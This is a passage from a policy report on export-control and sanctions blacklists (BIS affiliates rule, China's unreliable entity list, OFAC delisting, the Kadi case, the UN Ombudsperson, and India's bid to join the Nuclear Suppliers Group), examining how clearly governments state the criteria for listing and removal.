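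The threshold is precise, but applying it requires information that BIS doesn't publish. Suppose one listed company owns 30% of Tarn and another owns 25%. Neither controls it, but together they own 55%, so the rule covers Tarn. Or suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns half of Tarn. The listed company's indirect share of Tarn is only 30%, but the rule covers the holding company and therefore Tarn.

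A seller has to trace these ownership chains through company registers in several countries, some of which don't disclose owners. If a seller knew that a customer had a listed owner but couldn't establish how large the share was, BIS expected the seller to find out or apply for a licence. Many sellers would find it cheaper to refuse the order, even if the true share was 10%. Companies with something to hide are the best placed to conceal their ownership, so the burden falls most heavily on honest customers with complicated shareholdings.

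Even so, the old approach was too easy to evade, and a complete list of subsidiaries would be out of date within days. BIS could reduce the burden by publishing the affiliates it already knows about, with a warning that the list is incomplete. It did give affiliates a partial way out by letting them ask the committee to exclude them from their owner's entry.

None of this applies at present, because BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Exporters have to decide whether to pay for ownership searches under a rule that may return in five weeks or never. They can read the whole rule but have no indication of what the government will do.

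### China's Unreliable Entity List

China announced its own blacklist in 2019, soon after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and issued the rules for it in September 2020. Its commerce ministry can list foreign companies that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list those that break off normal business with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. These grounds are at least as vague as the American ones. But the rules let the ministry give a company time to correct its conduct, and a listed company can apply for removal.

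A seller that goes further than American law requires can therefore get into trouble in China. If it drops a customer because it can't work out who owns the company, the Chinese government could call the decision discrimination, even though the US government won't object. The seller could more easily defend a refusal by pointing to a published American requirement than to its own doubts about the customer.

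China has used its unreliable entity list as a bargaining tool. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it listed 11 American companies and barred them from trade with China and new investment there. It later suspended those measures. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) says the talks took place in New York and Washington in September. Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with the 11.

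The Chinese suspension began on 10 November, a day after BIS extended its own suspension of the 50% rule, and both expire around 10 January 2027. The 11 American companies and the Chinese subsidiaries depend on the same negotiations, and their own compliance programmes are unlikely to affect the outcome.

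## Sanctions designations and the right to reasons

US Treasury sanctions go further than the Entity List because they can also cut a company off from its bank account. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the government's main financial blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals list, and freezes whatever a listed person or company owns in the United States. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, and most large foreign banks won't either, because they need access to dollars. People have challenged sanctions designations in US and European courts for more than twenty years, so there is much more evidence than in export control about what officials can disclose when judges require it.

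### How the Treasury designates someone

The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an executive order describing whom the Treasury may sanction. OFAC's investigators then write a memorandum arguing that a particular person fits the order, using anything from company records to intelligence reports. After consulting other departments, OFAC publishes the name without warning the target, who could otherwise move money within minutes.

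New sanctions listings rose from 880 in 2017 to more than 3,000 in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. By July 2026 the lists held more than 17,000 names, as Shalal (2026) reported for Reuters.

The criteria are public, but some are extremely broad. Two orders that President Obama signed in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, cover anyone who acts for a senior Russian official, directly or indirectly, and anyone who operates in certain sectors of the Russian economy, such as energy. The Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska challenged his 2018 listing under both orders and lost in *Deripaska v. Yellen* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that later heard the Hesai and DJI cases. The judges accepted that representing Russian energy companies at conferences counted as operating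 in the energy sector. Read literally, the criterion might also cover someone who runs a petrol station in Russia.

OFAC lists only some of the many people who meet the criteria, and the orders give no threshold for choosing among them. The court added that OFAC didn't have to show how sanctions on Deripaska in particular related to the emergency in Ukraine. A businessman can tell from a criterion this wide that he could be sanctioned, but he learns very little about how to avoid it.

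### What a listed person gets to see

Unlike most companies on the Entity List, a person on OFAC's list can ask a judge whether the agency had enough evidence. The judge may read classified material that the person can't, as the judges in Deripaska's case did.

The D.C. Circuit's *Fares v. Smith* (2018) shows how little OFAC may have to disclose. In May 2016 OFAC listed two Panamanian businessmen and their duty-free company for laundering drug money. When they asked for the file, OFAC sent them a copy almost entirely blacked out. The day after they sued, it sent a two-paragraph summary. Two months later it sent a longer one alleging, among other things, that couriers carried suitcases of cash to the company's shops at Panama City's airport and that the shops disguised the money with false invoices.

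The businessmen insisted that OFAC either release the evidence itself or drop the listing. The court refused, but stressed how narrow their case was. They hadn't disputed the facts in the summaries, asked for more detailed allegations, or asked a judge to check the blacked-out pages. The summaries were specific enough to be useful, and the men had already sent OFAC an independent audit of transactions at some of the shops. That audit would have been much harder to commission if OFAC had told them only that they posed a higher-than-normal risk.

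However, a summary has to cover every reason. In an earlier case about the charity Al Haramain, a different appeals court held that OFAC had violated due process by disclosing only one of its three reasons, but that the charity would have lost anyway.

### Asking to be removed

Section 501.807 of title 31 of the eCFR sets out how a listed person can petition for delisting. The person may argue that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the sanction, or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. They may also propose remedies, such as reorganising a company or having someone resign from it. OFAC can ask for more information and decline a meeting. It must give a written decision, but the section sets no deadline.

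A petitioner listed on several grounds must answer all of them, according to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide*. Someone who claims the listing never had a basis must rely on evidence that already existed when OFAC imposed the sanction. A petitioner who is refused can apply again, but OFAC may reject the new petition by citing its earlier decision unless the petition offers a new argument or evidence.

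In June 2026 OFAC opened an online portal for petitions, where a listed person can request what it calls a courtesy document, a list of unclassified sources that support the designation. The law firm Curtis (2026) explains that these documents typically list the exhibits, and that anyone who wants the wider record can still file a freedom of information request. A petitioner might therefore learn that officials relied on a certain newspaper article without learning which of its claims they believed. Where the real evidence is secret, Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) advises petitioners to concentrate on public information and on proof that their circumstances have changed. This is sensible advice for someone who has stopped doing business with a cartel, but less helpful to someone who never did any.

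People who petition for removal from sanctions lists often complain about delays. Export Compliance Daily's *New Russia Sanctions Leading to Surge in Delisting Requests* (2023) describes a lawsuit by petitioners who had waited three years for a decision. They said OFAC had not disclosed its "concerns", so they would have to file again to address them and become "hamsters on the OFAC wheel". Some delay is unavoidable, since a petition in effect asks OFAC to open a new investigation.

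OFAC expects about 300 submissions a year through the portal, according to its *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*. One commenter on the plan asked OFAC to publish the outcomes of petitions. OFAC replied that it couldn't adopt every suggestion because of technology and budget constraints, though counting approvals and refusals seems to require little technology or money.

Many people leave the list for reasons unrelated to a petition. In May and July 2026 the Treasury removed 160 outdated entries, including those for dead people and scrapped ships. When President Trump ended the order that authorised sanctions over violence in the West Bank, everyone listed under it came off at once, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

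### The terms for Rusal and En+

The clearest published account of an exit concerns three of Deripaska's companies. On 6 April 2018 OFAC listed the holding company En+ because he owned or controlled it, and two companies beneath it, the power producer EuroSibEnergo and Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium maker. Aluminium prices soared. In December, after eight months of negotiation, the U.S. Treasury Department (2018) wrote to Congress that it would lift the sanctions in 30 days, and set out what the companies had agreed:

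- Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall from about 70% to 44.95%, and he could never increase it.
- He would vote no more than 35% of the shares. Independent third parties would vote the shares of certain shareholders with family or professional ties to him.
- Eight of the 12 En+ directors would be independent of him, and half the board would be American or British.
- He would receive no cash for the shares he gave up, and future dividends would go into a frozen account.
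- En+ and Rusal would certify their compliance every month and send OFAC their board minutes.

OFAC kept the right to list the companies again if they broke the terms. En+ Group (2019) announced that the removal took effect on 27 January 2019.

The companies could have worked out some of the delisting terms alone. OFAC automatically blocks any company that a listed person owns 50% or more of, so Oleg Deripaska's stake in En+ had to fall below that. But OFAC had listed En+ for being owned *or controlled* by him, and it publishes no figure for control. The 35% voting limit and the eight independent directors came out of the negotiations. Because the Treasury described these terms publicly, the next company with a sanctioned owner can copy them.

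Publication also let outsiders object. A 2017 law required the Treasury to submit major changes to Russia sanctions to Congress for review. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against the deal, and 57 senators tried to block it, three short of the number they needed. The New York Times then obtained the full agreement and reported that Deripaska and his allies would together keep a majority of En+ and that the share transfers would relieve him of large debts. A careful reader of the Treasury's letter could have suspected the debt relief, because the letter disclosed that VTB, a Russian state bank, would take ownership of En+ shares already pledged to it as collateral for obligations of Deripaska's companies.

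Other companies shouldn't expect the same treatment. *OFAC Notification to Congress of its Intention to Terminate the Sanctions Imposed*, a page on sanctions.org, notes that the letter appears to be the only one of its kind made public. The Treasury had also said that the companies weren't its main target, and closing aluminium plants in Ireland and Jamaica would have hurt American allies, which gave the companies leverage that a small dealer in Lorvia would not have.

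Deripaska stayed on the list. He argued in court that he could hardly be operating in the energy sector if OFAC had delisted his energy companies. The judges replied that operating in a sector is much broader than owning companies in it, and cited his remaining stake, his votes and his right to appoint four directors. The companies had been able to negotiate over shares and board seats, but he still had no specific figure he could meet to be delisted.

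### Kadi and the list without reasons

European courts have demanded more. The leading case began in October 2001, when a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his money, and the European Union copied his name into its own law within days. Nobody gave him reasons, and the UN had no independent body he could ask for them.

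Kadi sued the EU. A lower court ruled against him in 2005 because it thought it could barely review a measure the Security Council had ordered. On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that decision and held that EU judges must review EU measures against fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a UN resolution. The EU could freeze assets without notice, because a freeze depends on surprise, but it then had to tell Kadi the grounds as soon as possible so he could answer them. The EU had never told him the grounds, so the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but gave the EU three months to fix the violation.

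The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to Kadi in October. He replied in detail in November, and the Commission listed him again before the end of that month.

The second round ended on 18 July 2013. The UN had already delisted Kadi, but the Court of Justice still had to decide whether the 2008 relisting had been lawful. The court ruled that it was unlawful and explained what a lawful one would require. Officials must give the person detailed and specific reasons, and consider the reply carefully and impartially. If the person then goes to court, the authority has to show that at least one reason, sufficient in itself to justify the listing, has a solid factual basis, and the person doesn't have to disprove the reasons.

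The court allowed authorities to show sensitive evidence to the judges alone, who then decide whether secrecy is justified. If it is, the judges may accept a summary for the listed person and, when they weigh the evidence, consider that he couldn't answer the rest. If secrecy isn't justified and the authority still won't disclose the material, the judges ignore it.

Most of the reasons given to Kadi were detailed enough. They named a foundation he had helped to set up, a man he had hired to run its European offices, and a bank in Sarajevo. One allegation, about companies in Albania, was too vague. But Kadi had answered the specific allegations, and the EU had no evidence to rebut his answers, because the UN committee had supplied only the summary. Any government that copies another's list runs this risk. If Lorvia banned a chip dealer because the United States had, its ministers might have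 to defend the ban in a Lorvian court without ever having seen the evidence for it.

Kadi fared worse in the United States, where a federal judge upheld his separate OFAC listing in 2012 under the usual deferential standard. OFAC removed him from the list in 2014.

The European rule has drawbacks. Intelligence agencies may prefer losing a designation to showing judges their sources. The EU's lower court adopted a procedure for secret evidence in 2015, but governments have been reluctant to use it and rely heavily on press reports and other open sources. Those are easy to disclose but aren't always good evidence.

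### Why this bank and not the others?

Britain's Supreme Court has also required the government to justify treating similar companies differently, which bears directly on tiers. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the country's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because it had served companies connected to Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a majority of the judges held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before the order took effect. A majority also found the order itself unlawful because the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat when every Iranian bank posed the risk that nuclear suppliers would use its ordinary services.

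The British decision is almost the opposite of the American ruling on DJI, in which the company's comparison with Volkswagen and Nokia Bell failed. Under the British reasoning, a government that restricted Poland but not Ireland would need to name a relevant difference between them. But the judges were divided, and the dissenters thought ministers deserved more latitude in foreign policy. The case also concerned a bank with business in London, and no court would treat a foreign state in quite the same way.

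The judges had held the Supreme Court's first closed hearing to look at secret evidence, and concluded that the evidence made no difference to the result. The bank later claimed about $4 billion in damages, and the Treasury settled in 2019.

### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, the Security Council responded to cases such as Kadi's by creating an Ombudsperson for the list he was on. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, then two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each stage by two months. The Ombudsperson then reports to the sanctions committee, which consists of all 15 Security Council members. Including the committee's time to decide but excluding translation, the deadlines add up to about nine months, or 13 with both extensions.

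A listing must have a reasonable and credible basis in the information available today, so a petitioner can win either by refuting the old allegations or by showing that he has changed. He doesn't see classified evidence, but the Ombudsperson puts the substance of the case to him, usually in person, and tests his answers. A 2024 resolution also provides for a redacted version of the report.

If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. A single government can no longer block a removal just by objecting, but any member of the US committee for the Entity List still can.

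By 26 September 2024 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions, and the committee had decided 102 of them through the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31 (*Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024). These decisions removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the sanctions list. Six months later the office had accepted one more petition and had two cases pending (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2025).

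A success rate of 70% suggests that many listings could not survive careful review by someone outside the governments that made them. It doesn't mean that 70% of the list is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some applicants had cut their ties with Al-Qaida since their listing. The office thinks some listed people don't apply because they don't know it exists.

Governments also decide how much the Ombudsperson can learn. In the two cases the office completed in mid-2024, seven states never answered its requests. The office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. When the committee keeps someone on the list, it doesn't always update the public summary of reasons to match the Ombudsperson's findings. The office considers this unfair to people who apply again.

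Critics have two larger complaints. The first is that the Ombudsperson's contract with the UN Secretariat gives little protection to someone whose job involves contradicting powerful governments. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who took the post in 2018, resigned in 2021 over its lack of independence. His successor, Richard Malanjum, has also pressed for changes. The second complaint is that the office covers only the list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida. People under the UN's other sanctions must go to a contact office called the Focal Point, which the Council strengthened in 2024 but which still can't recommend their removal. The Ombudsperson's own mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

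### States with a published way out

All these procedures are for people and companies. For a country's placement in a tier, the closest American parallel is the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Listing brings a ban on arms sales, tighter export controls and American opposition to World Bank loans. The criteria are in public statutes, which allow the secretary of state to list a government that has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism".

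The rules for lifting a designation are also public. After a fundamental change in a country's leadership and policies, the president can certify that the new government doesn't support terrorism and has promised not to. Otherwise, the president must certify that the government has given no such support for the past six months and has made the same promise, then wait 45 days while Congress considers the matter. None of the chip tiers had such definite rules for leaving them.

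Sudan followed the second route, but it had to do more than the statute required. The United States had listed it in 1993. Protests and a coup removed its long-time ruler, Omar al-Bashir, in April 2019, and the new civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, made delisting a priority. On 19 October 2020 President Trump announced that he would remove Sudan once it paid $335 million to American victims of terrorism and their families. Four days later he notified Congress and announced that Sudan and Israel had agreed to normalise relations. Hamdok had asked Washington that August to keep delisting separate from relations with Israel. The delisting took effect on 14 December.

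The compensation had some connection to terrorism, since American courts had held Sudan liable for helping the bombers of two US embassies in 1998. Relations with Israel were not part of the legal test. President Bush had used the list in a similar way in 2008, when he removed North Korea in return for steps on its nuclear programme.

The United States listed Cuba as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1982, and President Obama removed it in 2015 as part of a wider reconciliation. The first Trump administration put it back in January 2021, eight days before leaving office. Its main new ground was Cuba's refusal to extradite Colombian guerrilla leaders who had come to Havana for peace talks. On 14 January 2025, while the Catholic Church was brokering the release of 553 Cuban prisoners, President Biden moved to take Cuba off the list again, certifying that it had supported no terrorism in the previous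 six months. Trump cancelled the removal on 20 January, his first day back in office, though nothing Cuba did in those six days can explain the reversal.

A published exit path doesn't bind the government that publishes it. The statute allows a president to remove a country but never requires him to. A state that met every condition could still wait decades, or find that it also had to recognise a third country. In the model of effort under a threshold, this is the case where Lorvia sees a large chance of restriction whatever it does.

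Publishing the test in the statute still helped, because anyone could see that it didn't mention Israel, and Hamdok could make that argument in public. The five countries in the chip rule of November 2026 don't know the test, so they can't tell when a demand is irrelevant to it.

### Why banks refuse lawful business

Sanctions also provide the best evidence on over-compliance. *Friendly Fire* (Crozet and Hinz 2020) studies the sanctions that 37 countries and Russia imposed on one another from 2014. It compares actual trade with a model of trade without the sanctions, and estimates a loss of about $4 billion a month, of which the sanctioning countries bore $1.8 billion. Most of the exports those countries lost were goods that Russia had not banned. French customs records suggest that exporters had trouble getting trade finance, the bank credit and guarantees they rely on. Some of that trouble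 was intended, since the sanctions restricted lending to Russian state banks, so not all of the loss counts as over-compliance.

Crozet, Hinz and two colleagues then followed every French exporter month by month in *Worth the Pain?* (2021). New sanctions on Iran and Russia made firms less likely to sell there, and firms that depended more on trade finance suffered more. Lifting sanctions on Iran in 2016 did not detectably make firms more likely to sell there, and lifting them on Myanmar had only a small effect. A country that gets off a list may therefore not regain its old suppliers.

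Charities have the same trouble with banks. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on this issue, published a survey of 305 US nonprofits that work abroad. Two-thirds reported difficulties, most often delayed transfers. The answers are self-reported and don't separate difficulties caused by sanctions from those caused by money-laundering rules.

None of these studies varied the clarity of the rules while holding the penalties fixed, so they can't show which of the two makes banks refuse payments. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a bank earns $50 for handling a $20,000 payment. OFAC's enforcement guidelines, in the eCFR, set the starting penalty for an ordinary violation of that size at $25,000 if the bank didn't report it first. The bank should refuse the payment if it sees more than a 0.2% chance of a penalty, because 0.2% of $25,000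 is $50. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty is $250, so the bank refuses. It would accept the payment if guidance cut the chance to 0.1%, or if the chance stayed at 1% but the penalty were $2,500.

For a violation that OFAC considers egregious, the maximum is more than $370,000. Even at 0.1%, the bank would now expect to lose over $370, and it would accept the payment only if the chance were below about one in 7,500. Hardly any guidance could make it that sure. The largest penalties are far bigger. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Unclear rules were not the reason, since BNP had deliberately hidden the transactions, but every other bank saw how large the penalty was.

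Events in 2016 suggest that explanation alone doesn't reassure banks once penalties reach this level. After the nuclear deal with Iran, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to tell them they could do legitimate business in Iran. Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC and a former head of sanctions policy at the US Treasury, answered in the Wall Street Journal that his bank had no intention of doing so. HSBC had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions. Levey also pointed out that many American sanctions on Iran remained, so the doubt was partly about the law as well as the penalty.

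Better information can still help where a bank can't tell who is on the list. Pasquali, in the trade publication moneylaundering.com, describes a Cuban named Daniel Garcia, whom OFAC had identified only as the manager of a talent agency. OFAC delisted him in January 2017, after 23 years. Compliance officers regard the entry as a case study in how a listing can shut namesakes out of banking for years. A date of birth would have helped the other Daniel Garcias, though a statement of criteria would not. In July 2026 OFAC improved the identifying details in 22 entries, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

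## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their exports of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. Seven governments founded it in 1975 because India had tested a nuclear device the year before. India has formally sought membership since 2016. The group publishes exact conditions for selling nuclear goods to a country, but only loosely defined factors for admitting a new member.

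### Conditions for buying nuclear goods

The group explains its rules in a document that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, publishes. The latest version is *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Two public lists set out which goods the rules cover. The trigger list, first published in 1978, covers items specially designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Exporting any of these items triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The dual-use list, added in 1992, covers items that ordinary industry also uses.

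Before buying anything on the trigger list, a government has to give formal assurances, for example that it won't use the item in a nuclear explosive. Most countries must also accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all their nuclear activities, not only those that use imported goods. The exceptions are the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they tested weapons before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

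A government can easily tell whether it meets the condition on safeguards. By the end of 2024, 182 states had signed up to safeguards inspections, according to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025). But the suppliers kept some discretion. Under a principle they adopted in 1994, a supplier should refuse a sale that might help spread nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition.

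Each member writes the guidelines into its own law and decides which exports to license. Joining the group gives a country a vote on the rules and access to confidential discussions about smuggling and refused licences. It doesn't bring easier import terms, because members that import nuclear goods have to give the same assurances as everyone else.

### Factors for joining

According to the IAEA document, members considering an applicant should take account of five factors, "among others". The applicant should:

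- be able to supply goods on the lists, or have them pass through its territory
- follow the guidelines
- have export-control laws that put the guidelines into effect
- belong to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, comply with it fully and, as appropriate, accept full-scope safeguards
- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction

Members weigh these five factors, but a country that satisfies them all has no right to join, and members may admit one that doesn't. They had done so before they adopted the list in 2001. Stewart and Sultan (2019), in *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, point out that France helped found the group while it was outside the NPT. Argentina joined the group in 1994, ten months before it became a party to the treaty, and Brazil joined more than two years before becoming a party. But Argentina and Brazil had already agreed to joint inspections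 of their nuclear material, and France already had nuclear weapons.

Every member must also agree to admit an applicant. If each of the 48 governments were 98% likely to accept and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 38% (0.98^48). Governments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but an applicant that nearly every member supports can still fail. Each new member adds another possible veto, and the European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) warns that expansion makes agreement harder.

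### From the 1974 test to the 2008 exemption

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test, which it called peaceful, in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Hibbs (2024) writes in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that Canada's 1954 agreement with India may have allowed such a test. The American agreement did not, and four years before the test the State Department had told its embassy in India that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive was "tantamount to development of nuclear weapons". The suppliers' guidelines removed the ambiguity about peaceful explosives by ruling out nuclear explosives of any kind.

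Canada stopped helping India's nuclear programme after the test. Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian reactor in Rajasthan and then built more based on its design. As with India's supercomputers, exclusion encouraged domestic production but didn't end the need for imports. In 2008 Indian reactors were running at only about half their capacity because the country was short of uranium.

The exclusion was never complete. Until 1992 the group's members could sell India a reactor if inspectors had access to that plant. They then required full-scope safeguards for new sales, but India would not accept these safeguards because they would have opened its weapons facilities to inspectors. Russia still supplied some fuel, arguing that a refusal would create safety risks. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month.

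The United States had pushed for the 1992 condition but later wanted an exception for India, which President George W. Bush saw as a counterweight to China. In July 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, he promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh to try to change American law and "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes". On 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure, the suppliers agreed to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.

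The exemption, published as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists what India had done or promised. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect those it declared civilian. It would sign an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access. It promised not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, to match its export controls to the group's lists, and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It would also work towards a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

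In return, members could sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civilian facilities. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* noted at the time that the exemption did not directly mention what would happen if India conducted another nuclear test.

India's commitments were therefore public, but the group didn't offer the same terms to other countries that made them. It described the commitments as steps that India had "voluntarily taken" and adopted a policy for India alone. Pakistan could take all the same steps and still have no claim to an exemption. BIS took the same approach to the UAE in July 2026.

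### The membership bids and the Grossi draft

India applied to join the group in May 2016. Pakistan wrote to the IAEA on 18 May to say it would follow the guidelines, and applied for membership the next day, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply at the same time as India.

Members discussed the question in Seoul that June. China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, said that NPT membership was one of five criteria the group had set, according to Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India*. His statement made NPT membership sound more like a condition than the published wording does. The United States had argued since 2011 that the factors weren't binding. Members agreed to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting countries outside the treaty, according to World Nuclear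 News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

Outside experts had already proposed firmer rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) published a proposal for 14 conditions that any country outside the NPT would have to meet. Within the group, Rafael Grossi, who had just finished his term as chair, sent members a draft on 6 December 2016 with nine points for applicants to confirm. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) printed the text from a leaked copy. The table summarises each point and how members could have checked it.

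| What the applicant would confirm | How members could check it |
|---|---|
| A "clear and strict separation" of civilian and other nuclear facilities | With difficulty, because the draft did not define "strict" |
| A declaration to the IAEA of all civilian facilities | By reading the declaration, though the applicant would decide which facilities were civilian |
| An IAEA safeguards agreement covering those facilities | By checking that it was in force |
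| An additional protocol covering them | By checking that it was in force |
| No use of imported items in uninspected facilities | Only partly, since inspectors would not visit those facilities |
| No nuclear explosive tests | By monitoring for explosions after admission |
| A description of its plans to support the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | By reading it, though almost any description would do |
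| Support for disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy | With difficulty, because the draft set no standard |
| A promise not to block other applicants from outside the NPT | By watching how it acted on the next application |

The draft was clearer than the 2001 factors, but it didn't guarantee entry. Grossi wrote that the commitments would "augment" an application, which all 48 members would still have had to accept.

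The Arms Control Association thought the draft's membership criteria were far too weak. India could claim it had already met them all, so it would have gained membership without accepting any new restraint. Every existing member had signed the test ban treaty, but the draft asked applicants only to describe their policy on it.

Pakistan's foreign ministry complained on 28 December that nobody had shown it the draft membership terms. It called the reported terms "clearly discriminatory" because they were modelled on India's exemption, according to *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (Davenport, 2017). Pakistan was one of only two applicants the draft would have affected, but it learned of the terms from the press.

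The members never adopted the draft. One government objected to the procedure, and others thought that it favoured India.

### Equal criteria or India's record

Pakistan wants the group to set one standard for all countries outside the NPT, partly on principle and partly for a practical reason. Kazmi warned in *Expansion Of NSG* that if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's membership for ever. Grossi's ninth point dealt with that danger, but Pakistan also objected to the draft because, unlike India, it would still have needed an exemption from full-scope safeguards to buy reactors from most other members, even after joining.

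China also favours equal criteria, saying that admitting India alone would discriminate against other countries outside the treaty. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits China, which is India's rival and Pakistan's main nuclear supplier. China has sold Pakistan reactors over many members' objections, claiming that it had agreed to the sales before the 1992 condition. Several governments with less at stake in the rivalry also wanted criteria before they decided.

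India's supporters reply that its conduct sets it apart from Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading Pakistani nuclear scientist, passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as Pakistan confirmed in 2004, and India has had no similar scandal. But India broke the spirit of its agreements with Canada and the United States in 1974, and The Strategist's *India’s quest to normalise its nuclear status* argues that, apart from the Khan affair, the two countries' recent records are broadly comparable.

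Stewart and Sultan reached a similar conclusion after comparing the two countries' laws and facilities. Pakistan had placed all its civilian reactors under inspection, while India had left some civilian facilities out. India was issuing a few hundred export licences a year, but Pakistan had not yet issued any for nuclear-related goods, so its controls seemed good as written but were largely untested. Members could reasonably prefer India for its experience or Pakistan for its inspections, and without agreed criteria neither country can show that it has the better record.

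### What a published rule would have changed

If the group had made NPT membership a firm condition for joining in 2001, India could have known that it would never get in while it kept its nuclear weapons, because the treaty would accept India only as a country without them. India would probably still have sought the 2008 exemption, because its access to uranium depended on the conditions for buying, not on membership in the group. But it might have skipped the 2016 campaign to join.

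A rule based on the Grossi draft would have helped India while requiring little of it. If the group had also made applicants sign the test ban treaty, India would have had to choose between signing and staying out. It might have refused to sign, but members would have had something to gain from admitting it.

Pakistan would have learned more than India from a published rule. It can't easily tell whether the main obstacle is Khan's network, its lack of licensing experience or the preferences of India's friends. It could gain experience by licensing exports, but it can do nothing about the other two. With a clear rule, it might have known that several years of well-run licensing would be enough.

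China might have found an Indian application harder to oppose if India had met a rule that applied to everyone. But the group decides by consensus, so China could still have blocked it.

### Control lists, catch-all controls and watch lists

The group has been much more successful at agreeing on goods than on countries. Its lists are public and detailed, and it publishes a short explanation of each change, according to Maletta and colleagues. Governments outside the group can copy the lists, and by 2015, 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists.

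Suppliers worry, however, that buyers can learn from a detailed list what they can get without a licence. For example, the dual-use list covers certain frequency changers if they can run at 600 hertz or more. These devices control the speed of electric motors, and enrichment plants use them to drive centrifuges. Some manufacturers limit their ordinary models to just under 600 hertz so that they can export them freely. This is harmless unless a buyer can remove the limit, so the group also controls software that unlocks the higher speeds.

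Iraq exploited a larger gap in the 1980s. Although it was a member of the NPT, it secretly bought dual-use goods that weren't on the trigger list and used them to make equipment that was on it. This is good evidence that a buyer can work around a published list. The suppliers still kept the list public. They published a second one for dual-use goods in 1992, and made the first more detailed. The Zangger Committee, an older group of suppliers with its own trigger list, greatly expanded the section on enrichment in 1994, according to its working paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

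In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added catch-all controls to its guidelines. These let a government require a licence for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A 590-hertz device that needs no licence when it is going to a paper mill needs one when it is going to a secret centrifuge plant. Buyers can therefore no longer avoid the controls by staying just below the technical limit. But catch-all controls can lead to over-compliance, because a seller can check a specification much more easily than a customer's intentions.

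Governments also keep unpublished watch lists of suspicious buyers. The US State Department, for example, checks applications for arms exports against one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a confidential system with a similar effect. When a member refuses to export a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they are supposed to consult that member before approving the same sale. A refusal by Germany could therefore make it harder for an Indian company to buy from the other members, and the company might never learn why.

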